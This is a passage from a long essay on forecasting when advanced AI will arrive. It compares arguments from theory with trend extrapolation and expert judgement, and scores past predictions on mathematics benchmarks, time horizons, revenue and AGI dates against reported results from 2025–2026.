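Mateusz replied in the comments that unlimited retries show only that developers will get there eventually. Demski had claimed a 60% chance by 2030, and that estimate depends on how many shortcomings need fixing. If the shortcomings all have one deep cause, fixing them one at a time might not address it. Mateusz was right that retries alone don't justify going from "eventually" to a specific deadline, whether 2030 or 2035.

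By the end, Demski had lowered his probability to about 30%. He estimated that companies find a major new training method about once every two years, which left time for only one or two before 2030, and he expected growth in spending on computing power to slow around 2028. Benson-Tilsen still couldn't see how anyone could arrive at a probability that high.

### The mathematics of 2026

In 2025, both men agreed that language models did badly at novel problems. Demski reported that when he asked one to prove a new theorem, the proof usually looked plausible but contained a basic error. Often it assumed what it was meant to prove. Newer models only made the errors harder to spot. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that by August 2026, AI had contributed to solving three problems from well-known lists. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November,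 according to MoveTheNeedle.news. The premise both men shared is no longer true, at least in mathematics.

Many mathematicians were surprised too. In July 2025, sixteen months before the proof came, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He reasoned, sensibly, that competition problems take people about an hour and a half while research takes months or years, but he allowed that the obstacles might fall soon.

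These results fit Demski's view that current methods are limited to what people can test, since a computer can check a proof line by line. They are therefore weaker evidence about work that is harder to check.

Benson-Tilsen had thought that in the next few years language models probably wouldn't come up with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians found as interesting as human ones, do insightful science on their own, or match the models of the time with 300 times less training data. A proof of an old conjecture doesn't clearly meet any of these criteria. Litt made a similar distinction in February 2026. In Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he admits that he had misjudged even existing models and expects to lose a bet on which he had given three-to-one odds, but he still asks whether a language model could invent a concept as important as a scheme, one of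 the foundations of modern geometry. Pixton (2026), in *LLMs in math 2026*, writes that language models had begun to improve his understanding of mathematics that year, though the effect was "still relatively small".

So the results weaken Benson-Tilsen's position but don't refute it. Suppose, for illustration, that mathematical results like those of 2026 were ten times as likely if AGI was coming by 2030 as if it wasn't. Someone who started at Demski's 30% should then move to 81%, and someone who started at 1% should move to 9%. Benson-Tilsen could also dispute the ratio. If proving theorems and inventing concepts are very different abilities, the ratio might be only 2, which would move him from 1% to 2%.

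It matters whether people drew that distinction before the results came in. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, written in 2025, treats whether language models will "solve math" as mostly separate from their general progress. Anyone who believed this at the time can consistently say that the proofs changed little, but someone who first drew the distinction in November 2026 has a weaker case. Demski had worried about this in the debate, because people can keep redefining creativity as whatever AI can't yet do.

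One commenter on the debate took a more testable position. He thought weak agency was a better reason for doubt than weak creativity, and said he would change his mind if AI reached time horizons of 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks. METR's estimates have since passed that range, although Naam and others would dispute whether the tasks are realistic enough.

### Deep theory and trend lines

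Yudkowsky had a similar argument with Paul Christiano in late 2021, in conversations that MIRI published. Christiano expected AI's effects to grow fairly smoothly. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI worth trillions of dollars, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is still worth a great deal, because so many companies are looking for profitable improvements. He had earlier made this expectation specific by predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

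Yudkowsky distrusted smooth trend lines. After almost any invention, people can find some quantity that had been rising steadily, but they often can't say beforehand which quantity matters. A language model's next-word prediction improves very regularly with size, but nobody could tell from that curve when a model would learn to write a working program. He put more weight on a theory of what general intelligence is and does. His favourite evidence was human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain led to a species that went to the Moon.

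Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in these conversations, asked what the theory had predicted in advance, because a deep theory can seem to explain everything that has already happened. He wanted successful new predictions like those that make scientists trust their best theories. Yudkowsky compared his position to that of someone who understands conservation of energy. Such a person can reject a design for a perpetual motion machine without finding the faulty part, but can't always say what the machine will do instead.

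The comparison with conservation of energy explains how a theory can justify confidence about an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. But we trust conservation of energy because it has held up in an enormous number of measurements, any of which could have contradicted it. Yudkowsky's theory has no such record, so Ngo's request was fair. Christiano's trend lines yield more predictions, but their weakness is that each one needs a bridging premise to connect it to advanced AI.

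Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on, but eventually settled on whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025, AI models solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold and, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), happened sooner than most mathematicians had expected. Yudkowsky hadn't thought this likely either, but the result favours him by a factor of two. That is weak evidence in a disagreement about how the whole future will go.

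### Hume's case for experience

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume would have sided with the people asking for data. He argued that nobody can discover causes by reasoning alone. Someone with no experience of fire, for example, couldn't work out from its light and warmth that it would burn him. In his essay "Of Commerce", Hume also warned that people making plans shouldn't "connect too long a chain of consequences together", because something will happen to upset their plans.

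Applied to AI, Hume's view favors studying real systems and staying very uncertain about everything else. Davidson's isolated forecaster, who knows nothing about what AI can do, lacks the evidence that a follower of Hume would consider most important. They would trust a forecast about superintelligence even less, because nobody has any experience of superintelligence.

This is a good objection to long chains of reasoning, but a poor one to arguments from principle in general. The argument from brains, for example, starts from something everyone has observed. Hume's doubts also apply to trends. He pointed out that past experience cannot prove that the future will resemble it, and that habit, not logic, makes us expect the sun to rise. Benson-Tilsen was in effect putting Hume's question to people who extend benchmark curves. Someone who takes Hume seriously should be less sure of any claim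 that advanced AI is near or far away.

### What the record said about flight

Felin and Holweg argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that people sometimes do well to believe something the evidence seems to contradict, and they use human flight as an example. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte used data on birds to argue that people would never build a flying machine. He observed that no bird heavier than about 50 pounds can fly, and that the largest ones that do, such as turkeys and bustards, have difficulty getting off the ground. Lord Kelvin and the astronomer Simon Newcomb were also sceptical. The glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in an accident in 1896. After Samuel Langley's machine failed in public in 1903, the *New York Times* suggested that success might take one to ten million years, but the Wright brothers flew nine weeks later.

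Wilbur Wright wrote that he had been "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". The Wright brothers studied why each attempt at flight had failed, while others counted the failures. They concluded that they had to solve the problems of lift, propulsion and steering. They watched how birds position their wings in a turn, and they built a wind tunnel to test wing shapes. Their measurements showed that some of Otto Lilienthal's figures for lift were too high.

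A rational Bayesian of the time could have believed in flight, although Felin and Holweg say otherwise, because the failed attempts were weak evidence against it. Early failures are to be expected whether success is a month away or impossible. If Langley's machine had a 90% chance of failing in a world where flight was near and a 99% chance in one where it was impossible, its failure raised the odds that flight was impossible by a factor of only 1.1. LeConte's data were accurate, but he relied on a faulty bridging premise, that a limit on muscle and feathers was also a limit on engines and canvas.

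The Wrights relied on evidence to succeed. They used their theory to decide what to measure, then used the measurements to correct the theory. The theory didn't let them predict when they would fly. Two years before the flight, Wilbur thought success was decades away.

Felin and Holweg admit that they picked the example with hindsight, and that it is hard to tell delusion from foresight in advance. Many inventors with firm theories built machines that never worked, and few people write about them. The example shows that a record of failures can mislead, but it doesn't show how often a theory that contradicts such a record turns out to be right.

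They also use it to argue that AI can't produce this kind of forward-looking theory because it learns from past data. A language model trained on the writings of 1900 might well have agreed with Kelvin. But their broader claim, that such models can't go beyond their training data, is hard to reconcile with the proofs of 2026.

### Changes of mind that people can see coming

Many people became much more worried about AI when they tried GPT-4. Joe Carlsmith thinks some of them should have been worried already. In *Predictable Updating about AI Risk* (2023), he argues that if you expect future evidence to persuade you, you should partly change your view now.

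He means that the average of your possible future estimates should equal your current one. You can still predict which way you will probably change your mind. If you are 99% sure who won an election and are about to open the newspaper, you will almost certainly become surer, but the small chance of a large drop balances the likely small rise. The woman with the benchmark had a 66% chance of raising her estimate to 27% and a 34% chance of lowering it to 6%, which average out to the 20% she started with.

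Carlsmith's main example uses GPT-6, which was then years away. Suppose you are 80% sure that it will be "scary smart". If it is, you will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your probability today should then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But a frightening model is hard to take seriously before it exists. Asked in advance, you might guess that it would raise your estimate only to 20%, which would make your probability today 18%. At 20%, a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe is worth $20, so you would happily agree now to sell one for $30 if GPT-6 turned out to be scary smart. When the time came, you would think the ticket was worth $50.

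He had made this mistake himself. He once published estimates of a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that people would develop the relevant kind of AI by then. Together these implied that if he saw such an AI, he would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8%, which wasn't how he expected to feel.

The rule also limits how likely a large rise in your probability can be. If your probability is *p*, and there is a chance *q* that it will rise to *x* times *p*, then *q* × *x* × *p* can't be more than *p*, so *q* can be at most 1/*x*. The chance that your probability will double should therefore be at most 50%, and the chance that it will grow tenfold at most 10%.

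Carlsmith's arithmetic about catastrophe also applies to arrival dates. Suppose someone gives advanced AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2035, but thinks there is a 50% chance that seeing the next two years of models will raise their estimate to 40%. Their estimate today should then be at least 20%, which is half of 40%. They can keep it at 10% only if they think the increase is less likely than that, or that it would be a mistake.

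It is sometimes reasonable to expect your estimate to change and still not adjust it in advance. A person who is afraid of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate now. An impressive demonstration of AI could have the same effect. Carlsmith usually trusts his future self more than his present self, because he will have seen more evidence by then, but he calls this a matter of judgement.

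A steady rise in worry can also be legitimate. In an example he credits to Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign saying so one mile ahead. You will probably see no sign, and you should then raise your estimate of the risk to 10%, but not to 50%. You would still expect to survive.

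This offers a rough check on forecasters. If someone's probability of early arrival rises from 10% to 40%, that rise should have had at most a one-in-four chance beforehand. A careful person can make such a revision, but it is more suspicious when most people in a field do, as they have with AI. Even then, many revisions in the same direction may reflect one shared mistake, because forecasters read the same papers and each other's forecasts.

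Carlsmith once overheard someone say that he would accept evidence as a reason for concern, but "only a priori arguments for comfort". This violates Bayes' rule. If seeing something would raise a probability, not seeing it must lower that probability, at least slightly. A sceptic who dismisses every benchmark that AI solves but cites every one that it fails makes the same mistake. Anyone who wouldn't have lowered their probability to 6% if developers had failed at the first benchmark wasn't justified in raising it to 27% when they solved it.

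## How forecasts from argument, trend and judgement have scored

People have published predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and enough of those dates have passed to compare some of the methods behind them. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities.

### Ninety-five dates

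Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. These years were often half a century apart. He and Sotala used them to test two popular jokes about the field. The first is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. This seems unfair, since only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy fell within five years of it. The second joke, that AI is always about twenty years away, has more support, because 34 of the 95 predictions put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead.

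They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but this was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a spreadsheet column that they had apparently read as separating experts from non-experts. The column actually recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

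| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Experts' forecasts differed from other people's, and those who worked on AGI expected it soonest. They may have known more, but people who think AGI is near are also more likely to choose it as a career. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that optimistic predictions are more likely to get published, and finds no large bias plausible besides these two.

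The spreadsheet error didn't affect what Armstrong and Sotala wrote about method. Research on expertise suggests that people judge well when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. People forecasting the arrival of AI have neither advantage. Armstrong and Sotala recommended dividing the problem into parts, building explicit models and making short-term predictions that can soon be proved wrong.

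They also distinguished insight from grind, which is progress through hard work and money. Managers can schedule grind fairly well, but nobody can schedule an insight, such as the one needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was their example. People who make "Moore's law, hence AI" forecasts treat AI as pure grind, usually without showing that it needs no new ideas. MIRI tells a story about the mathematician David Hilbert that supports the point about insight. In the early 1920s he is supposed to have said that his audience would probably all live to see the Riemann hypothesis proved, that some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and that none would see a proof that a certain number is transcendental. Mathematicians proved the transcendence result within a few years and Fermat's last theorem in 1994, while the Riemann hypothesis remained unproved until 2026.

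Two older sets of forecasts did better. In a 1973 survey of experts, the most common answer to when computers would reach adult human intelligence was "more than 50 years". That was right, but it set no upper limit. The other success was in forecasting computer chess. In 1989, participants in the World Computer Chess Championship guessed when a program would beat the human world champion. One of the 43 picked the correct year, 1997, while 28 picked a later year and one said never. Kurzweil extended the trend in computer chess and was almost exactly right. Chess ratings measure the ability he was predicting, so he needed no bridging premise, an advantage that AGI forecasters lack.

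### Two questions, 69 years apart

A survey avoids the bias towards published optimism, but the answers depend heavily on the question's wording. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collected answers from 2,778 AI researchers. They gave an even chance of unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but an even chance of all occupations becoming fully automatable only by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats this gap as a serious weakness of expert surveys.

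An occupation consists of tasks, so the date when machines can do every occupation shouldn't be later than the date when they can do every task. The smaller survey that Yudkowsky discussed in 2017 had the same inconsistency, so it isn't a fluke of one sample. At least one of these medians will turn out to be badly wrong, and critics and admirers of AI researchers can each cite the one that suits them. The wording of the question also affected the dates far more than a year of news did. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for "every task" moved 13 years earlier, less than a fifth of the gap between the two questions.

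Forecasts are easier to score when they concern a definite result and a near deadline.

### Olympiad gold and FrontierMath

Superforecasters are people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. According to If Anyone Builds It, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. Christiano had said 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%.

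A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. On this question the superforecasters scored 0.95, Christiano 0.85 and Yudkowsky, taking his figure as 16%, 0.71. One question is a poor test, however, because even when a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives events a 2.3% chance, about one in 43 of them will happen.

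The superforecasters' other AI forecasts also underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and members of the public about the future of AI. Todd joined in August 2025. FrontierMath is a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. He forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, also well above the panel's average, but AI reached 53% a year before that deadline.

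Todd thinks he went wrong partly by treating percentages as if they rose in a straight line. If progress multiplies a score, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Near the top a score can't keep doubling, so it makes more sense to extend the trend in the odds. For FrontierMath, the accuracy of this method depends on the starting score. The best score was 2% late in 2024 and about 41% a year later, a 34-fold rise in the odds. Another nine months at that pace gives about 90%, close to what happened. But OpenAI's o3 model had lifted the score to 24% just before the end of 2024, and starting from there gives only about 55%.

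### The Millennium problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of seven unsolved problems. By 2024 mathematicians had solved one. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, all with papers at leading conferences, whose median forecast for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054.

Other forecasters expected it sooner, though not as early as 2026. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, even though substantial help to human mathematicians would count. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035 for a stricter question, which requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

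On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The proof shows that the equations can sometimes "blow up", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. The researchers of December 2024 had expected a wait of about thirty years, but it took less than two.

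A median of 2054 still leaves some chance of 2026. If the forecasters thought the chance was the same every year, their median implies about a 4% chance in the first 21 months, so the forecast was badly wrong but not absurd.

A forecaster who ignored AI and counted past successes would also have missed. Davidson found that mathematicians resolve about one in 170 well-known conjectures each year. At that rate, the chance that anybody solves one of the six remaining Millennium problems is 3.5% a year, and it reaches 50% only after about twenty years.

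Todd based his own low estimate on the argument that there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new insights. Daniel Litt had made a similar distinction between competition problems and research. The argument was sensible and may still apply to inventing concepts, but it led both of them to expect famous proofs to take much longer than they did. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict the wave of mathematical results in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". But so many people make forecasts that one correct prediction is little evidence that Schmidt's method was reliable.

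These proofs also make it harder to distinguish persistent effort from insight. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model needed 88 hours and that the company used 10,000 AI agents. If all the agents had worked the whole time, they would have done about a hundred years of continuous work. A company that can do that much work in four days may be able to schedule some discoveries that used to depend on one person having the right idea.

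### Forecasting one year ahead

Some forecasters were much more accurate. At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey about AI at the end of that year. Most had heard about it from its organiser, the AI Digest, on social media or in its newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, so they were unusually bullish. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

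| Measure | At the time | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
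| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Forecasters were nearly exact on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, too high on SWE-bench and too low on Cybench. Some made their forecasts worse by arguing that companies would be reluctant to report high cybersecurity scores for fear of attracting scrutiny.

The forecasters did worst on revenue, which they underestimated by nearly half. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but correcting it to $6.4 billion and tripling it for a year's growth would still have given only $19.2 billion. They overestimated public concern threefold.

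Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers, and to a lesser extent economic measures. So forecasters can't correct their errors by raising every estimate.

### Which trend to extend

In early 2025 a forecaster could extend either the long-run trend in AI progress or the faster one that had begun in 2024. Todd often forecast a rate halfway between the two, which was too slow because progress stayed on the faster trend. He also gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would speed up further.

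METR's time horizons allow a more exact comparison. On 20 April 2026, when LEAP began its eighth survey, the best measured horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters forecast 3.5. METR's original trend, in which horizons double every seven months, gives almost the same figures. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Doubling every four months from 1.5 hours would give about 6.4 hours by December. Todd had forecast six hours and thinks he is on track.

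The experts also gave 2030 as their median for an eight-hour horizon. Even the seven-month trend would reach that horizon in autumn 2027. So besides using old data, they expected the trend to slow down a lot.

Cotra made a similar forecast in January 2026 for horizons at 50% success. The best model's horizon was then about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent speed-up was real. In February, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. She then decided that her forecast was much too low, and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours by December.

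By November 2026, the best models METR tested had a time horizon of about 40 hours, or a working week. That is at the top of the 15-to-40-hour range that Cotra gave a 60% chance in January, and well below her revised guess. Starting from five hours in November 2025 and doubling every four months also gives 40 hours. The match is partly luck, because METR changed its tasks during that time. The right doubling time wasn't obvious in January, when the AI Futures Project was still using 5.5 months, which would have given about 23 hours.

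On these questions, extending the recent trend did best, averaging it with the older one came next, and the typical expert's judgement was worst. But extending an acceleration can overshoot, as with the disputed growth curve behind AI 2027, which projected horizons of about six weeks by the middle of 2026. Relying on an old trend is also risky. Cotra's largest error in her biological anchors forecast was a rate of algorithmic progress taken from research on a 2012 program.

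Preferring the recent trend also partly reflects hindsight. Progress happened to stay fast, but if it had slowed in 2025, Todd's halfway forecasts would have looked wise. MIRI cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that simple extrapolation is hard to beat in political forecasting too. That is a reason to expect extrapolation to do well again, but it doesn't settle how many years of data to use.

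### Company leaders and the economy

The heads of AI companies mostly erred in the other direction, though Todd found that they were only a little too optimistic, and that you would have done well to read "in six months" as "in six to 18 months". AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks three of their forecasts as wrong: Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. It counts one of the five forecasts it has settled as correct, but it collects the most prominent predictions, so that isn't a fair measure of how often the leaders are right.

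Nobody knows whether Todd's correction works over longer periods. In early 2025, Amodei forecast smarter-than-human AI in 2026 or 2027. Allowing up to three times as long would extend the forecast to late 2033, making the range too wide to be much use.

Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. This was a fairly safe forecast, since GDP and employment rarely change much within two years, but it was also a judgement that AI systems with high benchmark scores wouldn't quickly replace workers. Naam's comparison of benchmark tasks with companies' internal work suggests one reason the forecast was right.

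However, use and revenue grew faster than people expected. Most of the panel thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. Even AI 2027, which Todd considers one of the most accurate forecasts overall, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for all the leading companies by December may be too high.

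### Dates for AGI

Forecasters have revised their dates for AGI, but nobody can score those dates yet. The Metaculus community's estimate for the first "truly general AI" was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. If AGI arrives in 2033, the 2021 estimate was much too late, but if it arrives in 2050, that estimate was nearly right and forecasters later overreacted to ChatGPT. The revisions do suggest that the 2021 estimate deserved little confidence, since people who had already accounted for likely progress wouldn't usually change their estimate so much in two years.

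LEAP's figure of 2050 is a conditional forecast of when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system has to be commercially available and outdo top professionals, at a limited cost, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree on this before 2100 and, if it did, an even chance that it would do so by 2050. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a median of 2047.

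The 2050 median therefore leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Multiplying the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The experts put the 75% point at 2065, again assuming it happens, so the overall chance reaches one half in about 2057. They also gave a one-in-four chance by 2039 on the same assumption, or about 20% overall. (Multiplying medians from many people is only approximate.)

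The panel's large misses on benchmarks had little effect on its members' views of AI's long-term importance. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among experts who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rating rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. They might be too slow to learn from their mistakes, or they might think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work, in which case a surprise on FrontierMath would give them little reason to change their ratings.

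### Forecasting records and long-range claims

Olympiad gold, the FrontierMath scores and the Millennium proofs all concern mathematics and probably share a cause: training on problems whose answers a program can check. Like overlapping benchmarks, they shouldn't count as separate evidence. A forecaster who gave five such results a 10% chance each, and then saw all five happen, may have made only one mistake about a one-in-ten event. Most of the forecasts Todd compares cover only eighteen months, so forecasters had few chances to be wrong for different reasons.

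Success at short-range forecasting is also a poor guide to whose timeline to believe. In the survey of 421 people, those who expected machines to outdo human workers at everything by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil mainly disagree about how much we can learn from benchmarks, not about how fast the scores will rise, so both could predict next year's scores perfectly and still put AGI decades apart.

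Forecasting may also get harder. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the people with the best records earned them by taking trend lines for AI capabilities seriously, but did worse on politics, geopolitics and culture. These areas now have more influence on what happens with AI. For instance, a government ban could delay advanced AI by decades without appearing in any benchmark trend beforehand.

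Chalmers's argument that people will eventually build advanced AI and Landgrebe and Smith's argument that they never will have no score. Neither implies a probability for AI's FrontierMath result in 2026, so the 94% that AI reached did not count against either.
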